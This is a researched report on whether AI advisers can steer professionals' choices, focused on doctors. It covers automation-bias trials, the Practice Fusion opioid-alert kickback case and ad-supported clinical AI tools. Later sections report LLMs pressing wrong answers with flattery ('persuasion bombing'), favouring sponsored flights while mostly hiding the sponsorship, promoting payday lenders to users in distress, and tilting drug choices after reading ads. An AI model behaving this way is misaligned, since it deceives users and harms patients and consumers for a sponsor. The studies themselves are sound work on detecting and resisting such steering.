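The rise from 22.4% to 61.2% is an increase of 173%, more than forty times the 4% that is a fair middle value for the effect of a drug company's payments to a doctor. Much of that difference must come from the kind of choice participants faced. After choosing, they could keep the book or take $1 instead, and only 30% to 39% kept it, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Most people evidently did not care much which book they got. They also had no habit to overcome, whereas a doctor choosing a blood thinner usually has a favorite already. In addition, the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

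People the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their chosen book about as often as people who had used search, so persuasion did not make them value their choice less. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the chatbot group and 1.2 points in the search group, though most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

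### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Professionals know more about their subject than the public does, and knowledge seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't show how far the better-informed people moved in total. People could also count as better informed without knowing the issue as well as a cardiologist knows blood thinners.

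*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

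Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8.3 to 19.7. These scores are averages over six cases, and the second group saw errors in only three of them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

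This trial measures deference to errors rather than deliberate persuasion. The researchers chose the errors because they were wrong, and nobody stood to gain from them. The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. Its main lesson about biased AI advisers is that doctors deferred to errors even though they had been trained, knew that LLMs make mistakes, and could choose whether to look at the recommendations.

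Experience helps more than a short course, judging by a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, a drop about two fifths smaller. Real products would presumably be wrong less often, but that would also give radiologists less reason to look for mistakes.

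Citations can make doctors more likely to follow an LLM's advice, even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the LLM was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer 34% of the time if the LLM's answer had no supporting citation, and 77% of the time if it had one. When the LLM was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer 92% of the time if the LLM's answer had no citation, and 35% of the time if it had one.

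The answers with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. The result is still relevant to selling drugs through an AI, because an AI adviser can cite a real trial in every answer, much as a rep brings a journal reprint, and a company's own trials usually include some that favor its drug.

Wrong advice from AI also affects clinicians in ordinary clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where an LLM inside the medical records software gave clinicians advice in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters, so they were not following the LLM blindly. However, the reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. In 118 encounters,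 the clinicians' first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version. The study had no comparison group, so some of the clinicians might have made the same changes without the LLM.

A drug company usually wants doctors to choose one acceptable drug over another, which leaves them no error to catch. This suggests that AI advice favouring a product could get past doctors who would have spotted a wrong diagnosis. But doctors look for advice when they are unsure, and a family doctor who has prescribed the same statin for years may never ask which one to use. Deference to AI should therefore matter most for new drugs and unusual patients.

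### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

A study of employees at the Boston Consulting Group, a large management consulting firm, shows one way that asking an AI to justify its answer can fail as a defense.

The consultants first took part in a broader 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which tested 758 of them. In one part, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to decide which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet alone made the wrong brand look best, and the right answer depended on details in the interviews. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

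Among consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. Yet the recommendations produced with GPT-4 scored higher for coherence, so a manager who read only the final memo might well have preferred them.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a later analysis of 244 consultants' conversations with GPT-4. The task and the numbers match the brand experiment, so these are almost certainly the same people. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) reports that 72 of them, about 30%, tried to check GPT-4's output by questioning it. Some of the others may have checked the answer against the spreadsheet or the interviews without telling GPT-4.

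When a consultant first asked for a justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its original answer. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, complimented the consultant and gave assurances about its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, calculations and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The consultants used GPT-4 with its standard settings, so nobody had told it to sell anything.

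Neither Walsh nor Stackpole reports which brand the 72 consultants finally recommended. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, told Walsh that people end up persuaded or too worn down to resist. Access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate in the brand experiment, but the figures don't separate those who questioned it from those who accepted its answer. To find out whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, researchers would have to compare consultants who got the long defense with similar consultants who got a plain "I'm not sure".

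The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a single correct answer and points out that the study used a model from 2023. He also argues that an LLM asked to validate its answer will defend it, as a person would. That is a fair objection to the word "manipulating", but it doesn't make questioning the AI a better check. A doctor who suspects that an AI adviser is biased and asks why it recommended a drug will get the reasons in favor of the drug. The researchers recommend checking an AI's claims outside the chat.

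The consultants were doing much the same job as a financial or policy analyst, who also has to reconcile numbers with what people say. In a contested case, a judge hears from opposing lawyers, who have every reason to attack a one-sided argument, while a doctor alone with a screen has no one to challenge it. Some officials also decide alone, but others need several colleagues to agree. It would be a mistake to assume that judges and officials would lose as much accuracy as the doctors and consultants did.

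### Cases in which AI changed little

The most reassuring result comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a trial in two hospitals in western China of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The chatbot ran on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 111 specialists and randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it.

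The reports shortened consultations, which averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. To check whether the chatbot had affected the specialists' decisions, Tao and colleagues tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. They also found no clear differences in the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans that specialists recorded. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting what the AI had written.

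Part of the reason may be that the chatbot seldom contradicted the specialists. Its reports agreed with the specialists' notes on about two thirds of the diagnoses and conflicted with them in only 3% to 6% of cases across history, diagnosis and tests. Most of the remaining notes were blank. Advice that matches what a doctor would have done anyway does not change the decision, whether the doctor follows it or ignores it. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report. The reports contained no planted errors or paid promotion of a product, so the trial could not show how the specialists would have reacted to either.

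The trial would also have missed an effect as small as that of a typical sales visit, though drug companies profit from effects of that size. Suppose specialists prescribe a drug to 50% of their patients, and a tilted report raises that by 4 percent, to 52%. With about 690 patients in each group, chance alone often produces a gap of two or three percentage points.

In another experiment, giving patients access to LLM tools did change what their doctors prescribed. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) finds that the doctors prescribed less, and that the patients rated their visits lower and were less inclined to follow the doctor's recommendations. The researchers suggest that AI developers' cautious rules, which steer LLMs away from recommending specific treatments, influenced the doctors' decisions. No seller was involved, but if an LLM's general caution can affect prescriptions through the patient,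 a bias towards a product might too, without the doctor seeing any AI output that could raise suspicion.

Doctors also do not seem to favor an answer just because it comes from an AI. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital doctors in Israel rated answers to real questions about their patients. They gave LLM answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. When they did not know it, they rated answers by human researchers as more reliable and clearer than those by LLMs. The study is very small, and the questions differed between the blinded and unblinded stages. Less reassuringly, the doctors' satisfaction had no relation to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

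Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. All of them used AI, eight of them daily. Fourteen said that the decision remained with the doctor. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three admitted that an AI had strongly influenced them or nearly had. Several thought general practitioners were especially exposed because they often have no colleague to ask.

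Doctors have long said much the same about drug reps, and their prescribing records show that such confidence is a poor guide. The trainees had a better reason for it than doctors who accept lunches, because many reached their own view first and used the AI to check it. That habit should protect a doctor who already has a view. But the trainees also said they needed to know a subject to notice when the AI was wrong, and people tend to ask an AI about the subjects they know least.

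### What newer models change

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the doctors in Pakistan used ChatGPT-4o. The experiments on the public used newer models, the latest from the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then.

A current model might solve the consultants' brand problem, and they would then benefit from following it. The loss of accuracy in that experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how AI affects consultants now. Better models should also make fewer of the unintentional mistakes that experiments on deference rely on.

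It is less clear how much a stronger model helps a seller. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage to how much it could write, but doctors don't have more time to read when the model improves. A newer model could still choose better what to say in the few sentences a doctor reads. In the 2025 experiments, a later version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than an earlier one.

Doctors are more likely to accept biased advice from an adviser that is usually right. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and most of them then accepted errors they would have caught on their own. A doctor who has used an AI for a year and found it right about nearly everything has far more reason to trust it than they did. If the company behind the AI then takes money to slightly bias its advice on one class of drugs, the doctor will have no reason from experience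 to check that advice.

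## Paid influence inside the software that doctors consult

An opioid maker has already paid to bias software that doctors trusted. It helped design pop-up alerts, which are much simpler than an LLM, and the doctors who saw them did not know about its role. This case is the closest thing to a field test of a biased adviser, because the software company later admitted the scheme and researchers could track what its users prescribed.

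### How Practice Fusion sold an alert to an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records, and tens of thousands of clinicians used it. The company earned money partly by selling drug companies a place in its clinical decision support, software that gives doctors advice, alerts or answers while they treat patients. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal with prosecutors, describes how the company sold one alert to "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified the buyer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, according to VTDigger, a Vermont news site.

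Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which work over many hours. The label of its leading opioid reserved the drug for severe, lasting pain that other treatments could not control. The two companies began talking in the fall of 2013, at first about an alert that would help doctors screen patients for a history of drug abuse. They dropped that idea, and by March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become wary of high doses. The companies instead developed an alert to raise sales.

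Practice Fusion built its pitch around what it called Purdue's "brand objectives". Purdue wanted to reach patients who had never taken opioids and to move others off immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned it less money. A Practice Fusion employee forecast that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,100 a patient. Practice Fusion put the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost, a little above Carey and colleagues' estimate of $5.12 for every dollar spent on sales visits.

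Practice Fusion knew it was illegal to sell alerts based on the drug sales they would bring. "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," wrote the employee, who planned to explain the figures to Purdue in person. The company also added a research study to its offer, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records.

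By then, a marketing director at Purdue had reviewed drafts of the alert and asked for changes that would make it more likely to raise prescriptions. One was to include extended-release opioids among the treatments. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved that change.

### What doctors saw on the screen

The alerts went live on July 6, 2016. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another alert suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The last alert called for a treatment plan and offered an alphabetical menu of nine options, including physical therapy, ordinary painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist.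 Another option was opioid therapy, with extended-release opioids mentioned in parentheses.

The companies biased this menu by leaving information out, though it contained nothing false and no brand names. Four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published guidelines that preferred non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and told doctors who did start a patient on opioids to begin with immediate-release ones. Employees at both companies had read the guidelines. The menu nevertheless listed extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, even for patients whose pain was not severe or who had never taken an opioid. The companies had taken the other treatments from a medical journal article about opioid abuse, but they left out its advice on preventing abuse.

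Purdue could benefit without having its name on the screen. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, and a company with that share gains from almost any message that leads doctors to use more of that kind of drug. A doctor who checked for bias by looking for a brand name or a false statement would have found neither.

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 clinicians. In December, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also showed Purdue that patients on those drugs were the least likely of any treatment group it compared to report lower pain afterwards, although doctors may have given the drugs to the patients who were hardest to treat. A lawyer for Purdue pointed out that the program had not had a proper legal review and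 considered pausing it. Employees then gathered material for a review but did not explain the commercial purpose, and the alerts kept running.

The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before they stopped in the spring of 2019. Purdue's fee came to less than half a cent per alert, whereas Carey and colleagues assume that an additional sales visit costs $213.

### How investigators found it

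The investigation seems to have begun in March 2017 as an offshoot of a case against eClinicalWorks, a rival in electronic health records (EHRs), according to Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, a law firm's summary of the case. The government had accused eClinicalWorks of obtaining its official certification by deceit. Christina Nolan, the chief federal prosecutor in Vermont, said her office's investigators had discovered the Practice Fusion case, but she did not say how (Medical Xpress, 2020). None of these accounts mentions a complaint from a doctor.

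VTDigger reports that the alerts stopped only when Nolan's office told Practice Fusion that criminal charges were coming. The alerts therefore continued for about two years after the investigation began.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeited proceeds and $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The total covers more than the opioid alert, because the civil part also dealt with false statements about the software's features and thirteen other alerts sponsored by drug companies. According to the government, drug companies had helped to choose the guidelines behind sponsored alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion admitted only the conduct in the criminal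 case, and the other claims remained allegations.

Practice Fusion violated the federal Anti-Kickback Statute by taking money for a recommendation. The statute forbids a company to accept anything of value in return for recommending a product that a federal health program may pay for. In April 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", and contrasted this with a banner ad that could "influence prescribing behavior". The distinction between advertising and paid clinical recommendations also matters for free AI tools for doctors, which now rely on advertising revenue.

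The deal allowed Practice Fusion to use sponsored alerts only after an independent oversight organization had approved each one. In 2022, prosecutors alleged that the company had not given its first overseer enough access to information and witnesses, and had failed to hire a new one after the first resigned. Practice Fusion denied this but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted eleven more weeks under the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

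### What the alerts did to prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the alerts appeared when patients were in pain, so these clinicians might have prescribed more of these opioids even without the alerts. Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS [clinical decision support] Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They followed 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software under a federal program that began in 2011, long before the opioid alert existed, and compared them with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other companies' software. They counted the long-acting opioid prescriptions, which include extended-release ones, that each doctor's Medicare patients filled in a year.

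| Period | Practice Fusion doctors | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alerts | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alerts live from July 2016 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alerts removed in spring 2019 | 9.5 | 8.7 |

As the opioid crisis led to warnings and new rules, prescribing fell by 2.5 prescriptions a year among Practice Fusion's users and by 3.6 among the others, so the alerts seem to have slowed the decline. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the alerts raised long-acting opioid prescriptions by 5.9% while they were running, or about 0.8 of a prescription per doctor per year. Prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which Purdue was not trying to promote, showed no clear change.

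An increase of 5.9% is close to the estimates for a year of sales visits, but this one happened without sales reps or free lunches. A typical clinician had seen the alerts during hundreds of patient visits within the first five months, so each alert had very little effect by itself.

The effect did not fade when the alerts stopped. From 2019 to 2021, Practice Fusion's users prescribed 11.6% more long-acting opioids than they would have if their prescribing had followed the same trend as the other doctors'. By contrast, most of the effect of a sales visit for Seroquel was gone within three months. Li and Zhou argue that repeated alerts changed doctors' habits, and they estimate with a statistical model that these lasting changes account for about 54% of the effect during the alert years.

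Li and Zhou found evidence against another possible reason, that addicted patients kept coming back. The extra prescriptions went to more patients, and the average supply per patient did not clearly change. The increase was also at least as large among doctors who had moved to another city and so had mostly new patients, though the result for the number of prescriptions was only borderline. The result was clearer among the larger group of doctors who had changed their main employer or clinic.

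Only three years of data precede the alerts, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups would have stayed on parallel paths without them. Li and Zhou found that the result remains statistically significant if the groups drifted apart for unrelated reasons by up to three quarters of the largest drift seen before the alerts. A much larger drift could explain the result, but this is less likely because a general difference in attitudes to opioids should have affected short-acting opioids too.

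State limits on opioid prescriptions did not noticeably reduce the effect. Publicity may have reduced it more. In states where people searched for "Practice Fusion" on Google more than average in 2020 and 2021, the lasting increase was less than half as large as elsewhere. These states may differ in other ways, but it makes sense that doctors can correct for a bias only once they have heard of it.

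Li and Zhou estimate that the alerts cost Medicare's drug program about $2 million a year while they ran, which they consider close to Practice Fusion's forecast. But their figure covers only the Medicare patients of 5,401 doctors, and the alerts reached many times more clinicians, so Purdue may well have gained more than Practice Fusion had promised.

### Free AI tools that carry advertising

OpenEvidence, founded in 2022, makes an AI tool that searches medical journals and answers doctors' clinical questions. The company said about 650,000 American doctors used it in spring 2026. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish business article from October, reports that two thirds of American doctors use it and that the company is valued at $15 billion. Like Practice Fusion, OpenEvidence is free for doctors and earns money from companies that want to reach them. *OpenEvidence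 rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December the company began offering hospitals free integration with their records software. Doctors could then consult it inside the kind of software where Practice Fusion placed its alerts.

On its advertising page, OpenEvidence (2024) promises "an impenetrable separation" between its answers and its ads. The company says the two run on unconnected systems, every ad is clearly labeled, and advertisers can never influence an answer. No public evidence shows that these claims are false, and if they are true, OpenEvidence differs from Practice Fusion in the most important way. But a written promise is weak evidence by itself. Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to use Purdue's products.

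The policy allows a good deal of advertising. OpenEvidence accepts "contextual advertising", which usually means ads chosen to match what the reader is looking at, and "native advertisements", which resemble the material around them. Clicking an ad may lead to sponsored content on OpenEvidence's own platform, which a seller has paid to have shown or recommended. The company can also change the policy at any time. If it matches ads to doctors' questions, the ad system must receive some information from those questions. Such matching would not bias the answers, but it would let a drug company reach a doctor who is deciding on a treatment.

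OpenEvidence may also make plain mistakes, and Stenlund reports growing questions about how reliable it is when doctors use it to decide on treatment. A 2025 copy of a notice on the company's website called the product "an experimental technology demonstrator" and said it did not provide medical advice.

Outside tests have not settled whether the ads affect the answers. In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers chose its tool over all other AI chatbots combined. That result measures popularity. Most of the people whom the chatbot steered in the book-choice experiment did not notice, so satisfied users are poor evidence that a tool's answers are neutral. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would ask the tool the same clinical questions before, during and after an advertising campaign for a drug and check whether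 the answers changed.

Doximity, a professional network for doctors that sells marketing services to drug companies, offers an AI tool that competes with OpenEvidence. The two companies had sued each other, with claims of corporate espionage and harassment, and settled in October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). The settlement provides little evidence about whether advertising affects either tool's answers.

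### An advertisement beside the answer

A drug company can influence a doctor who uses an AI tool by paying for an ad beside the answer, without changing the answer itself. Doceree, the firm that sells "brand-trained" agents to drug companies, also runs a system that chooses when doctors see such ads. Rijo (2026), in *Doceree ties CTV and LinkedIn ads to 6 million verified physician IDs*, reports that signals from 185 links to records systems and from 2,000 medical publishers now trigger bids for drug ads. The ads can also reach the same doctor on LinkedIn and internet television (CTV).

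It is unclear how much such ads change prescribing. In the book-choice experiment, the chatbot's descriptions had far more influence than the order in which it listed the books. An ad outside the answer may therefore influence prescribing much less than one that affects the answer's wording. It could still keep a brand familiar, as repeated sales visits may.

### Promotional text that the model reads

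An LLM bases its answer on all the text it receives, some of which the user may not see. The company that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. The system prompt can include a sponsor's message.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to such a message. They set up 23 LLMs as assistants on a flight-booking site and, in the system prompt, asked them to favor certain airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, of which the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

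Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The models rarely lied about the flights, but when they recommended the alternative, most of them usually did not mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

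*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. These rates are rough because an LLM judged which flight each reply recommended, and the rate for the same open-weight replies ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the judge.

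Maier and colleagues also ran a large test on GPT-3.5, varying the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model seems to take price into account mainly when the user cannot afford the product. This could matter in medicine, where the doctor asking the question does not pay for the drug, although nobody has tested whether models respond to insurance as they do to wealth.

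Maier and colleagues then added one short request to the user's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
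| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which made the sponsored flight a wrong answer. Asking for the cheapest flight without mentioning a table worked almost as well with the open-weight models, so that instruction probably accounted for much of the effect. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs often has no such rule to give. Asking for "the best option" leaves the criteria to the model, and a sponsor's message can then influence the choice.

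Asking the model to disregard sponsorship also worked well, and it requires no rule. But doctors will only ask if they suspect there is a sponsor, and those who used Practice Fusion had no reason to suspect one.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In a separate test, they used the system prompt to instruct the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans, to a user who described serious money problems. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try the table request in this test. They argue that a person in financial distress cannot shop around, so only safer training of the models can protect them.

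### A drug ad in front of the question

A model can respond to an ad even if nobody asks it to favor the product. Researchers from Harvard and New York's Mount Sinai hospital system showed this in *The Lancet Digital Health*, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on a French website about medical AI. They gave twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a patient description and asked them to choose one of four drugs. In some trials, they put an ad for one of the drugs before the case. The ad was labeled as paid for and described the drug without asking the model to recommend it.

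*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that, in 33 physician-written cases, the ad raised the advertised drug's share of the answers from 35% to 47.6%, a relative increase of 36%. In four combinations of drug and model, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

The ads shifted the models' choice among acceptable drugs, which is also what a drug rep usually tries to do. They did not get the models to recommend an unsuitable treatment or a supplement with no evidence behind it, so a doctor who checked the answer against the guidelines would have found nothing wrong.

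The models also repeated the advertiser's arguments. When they chose the advertised drug and explained why in their own words, they included 52.7% of the ad's points, compared with 19.4% in their other answers. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the ad, and the models' stated confidence did not change.

The effect varied widely between developers. It was above 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test showed no clear effect. Given this variation, developers can probably make their models less susceptible to ads. The researchers used versions from February 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.

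The test has limits. The researchers put the ad directly into the question, whereas a company that keeps its ads and answers on separate systems would never show the ad to the model. They also tested only what models recommend, not whether a doctor would then prescribe the drug. Still, most of the models used the ad even though it carried a label that would warn a human reader, so the separation OpenEvidence promises is worth checking.

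### The choice of sources

A tool's answer also depends on the studies and guidelines it uses. In the Practice Fusion settlement, the government alleged that drug companies had helped to choose the guidelines behind sponsored alerts, so this form of influence is older than LLMs. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* draws on an archive of more than three million opioid industry documents to examine the industry's influence on NarxCare, another decision support tool, which uses AI to suggest changes in opioid prescribing.

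A biased choice of sources is hard to detect from a single answer. Suppose ten good trials compare two drugs, five favor each drug, and the tool cites four of the ten. If it picked the four at random, all of them would favor a given drug about 2% of the time (5 of 210 possible selections). If somebody had adjusted the ranking to prefer trials favoring that drug, all four could favor it every time. The doctor would see four genuine citations in either case, and doctors who see a citation are more likely to follow the advice. Someone who asked hundreds of similar questions could detect the pattern.

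A drug company may be able to influence an AI tool's answers without paying the AI firm. It can fund more trials of its own drug and publish the favorable ones, and a tool that accurately summarizes the journals will reproduce that imbalance. OpenEvidence's promise to keep advertisers away from its answers would not prevent this.

A review published in October 2026 found no study that demonstrated systematic commercial steering in consumer health chatbots. Wu and colleagues, Maier and colleagues and the drug-ad researchers all inserted the promotional text themselves, so they showed that steering is possible but not that any company does it. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The opioid alert ran for almost three years in software that tens of thousands of clinicians used, and the public learned of it only when prosecutors announced the settlement.

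## Estimating the effect of AI aimed at individual professionals

No published study shows how many professional decisions a paid-for LLM changes in a year, but the evidence on sales visits and AI persuasion allows a rough estimate. Working through the estimate shows which unknowns matter most.

### The calculation

*extra choices a year = professionals reached × promoted choices each makes × effect per contact × effective contacts × AI-to-human ratio − choices lost to rivals*

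The promoted choices are the number of times a year that a professional would pick the seller's product anyway, because the effect per contact is a percentage of that number. Effective contacts allow for diminishing returns, so three visits may count as fewer than two effective contacts. The AI-to-human ratio is the AI's effect divided by the effect of a human persuader with the same job.

If 10,000 doctors each prescribe a drug 100 times a year, they write a million prescriptions annually. A 4 percent increase from contact would give the seller 40,000 more. This estimate sets effective contacts and the AI-to-human ratio to 1 and ignores rivals.

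The 4% figure is uncertain. It is a middle value for the effect of a year of drug company payments, and doctors in the Medicare data received nearly three payments in that year, so "one contact" here means a typical year of lunches. The latest version of the Medicare study found a 1.8% rise in patients, which would give 18,000 extra prescriptions instead of 40,000. The estimate also depends on whether each doctor's 100 prescriptions are for the promoted drug or for its whole class. If they are for the class, and the promoted drug accounts for a tenth of them, the gain falls from 40,000 to 4,000.

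Additional contact has diminishing returns. If each further series of contacts adds half as much as the one before, two series have 1.5 times the effect of one, three have 1.75 times, and no number has more than twice the effect. The seller can then gain at most 80,000.

Rivals reduce this gain. In the Medicare data, doctors who accepted a payment for one drug also accepted one for a competing drug in 19% of cases. If a rival cancels half the gain from each doctor it also reaches, the seller loses about 4,000 of the 40,000 at that rate of overlap, and 20,000 if AI lets rivals reach every doctor.

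### The AI-to-human ratio

The available experiments give ratios from about 1 to about 3. Most come from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders. An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no advantage for AI. In its first experiment, 5,198 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher changed opinions by about the same amount, both immediately and five weeks later.

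| Comparison | AI-to-human ratio | Extra choices in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI with half a sales rep's effect (assumed) | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Chatbot and teacher's video (Chen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 40,000 |
| AI held to human speed and length, and coached debaters | 1.0 | 40,000 |
| AI and elite debaters | 1.6 | 64,000 |
| AI and canvassers, on opinions | 1.9 | 76,000 |
| AI and canvassers, on donations | 3.2 | 128,000 |

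The length of the AI's messages may explain much of the spread. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words over the whole conversation, fewer than the AI wrote in a single average reply to Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. Chen and colleagues' experiment also used older models.

The highest ratio, about 3, is the least precise. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 11.6. Dividing the AI's figure by each end of that range gives ratios of about 14 and 2. Any ratio also depends on how persuasive the human is, and a drug rep who brings lunch would be harder to beat than a canvasser typing in a chat window.

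These figures don't give a ratio for experts, because they come from attempts to persuade members of the public. The experiments on doctors and consultants compared people given different AI advice or none, with no human persuader as a benchmark. The opioid alerts in Practice Fusion's software come closest to a field estimate. They raised prescribing by 5.9 percent, about one and a half times the 4 percent for a year of payments, but for a different drug and through hundreds of pop-ups per doctor. A proper ratio would require randomly assigning some doctors to a rep and others to an AI promoting the same drug, then comparing their prescriptions over the following year.

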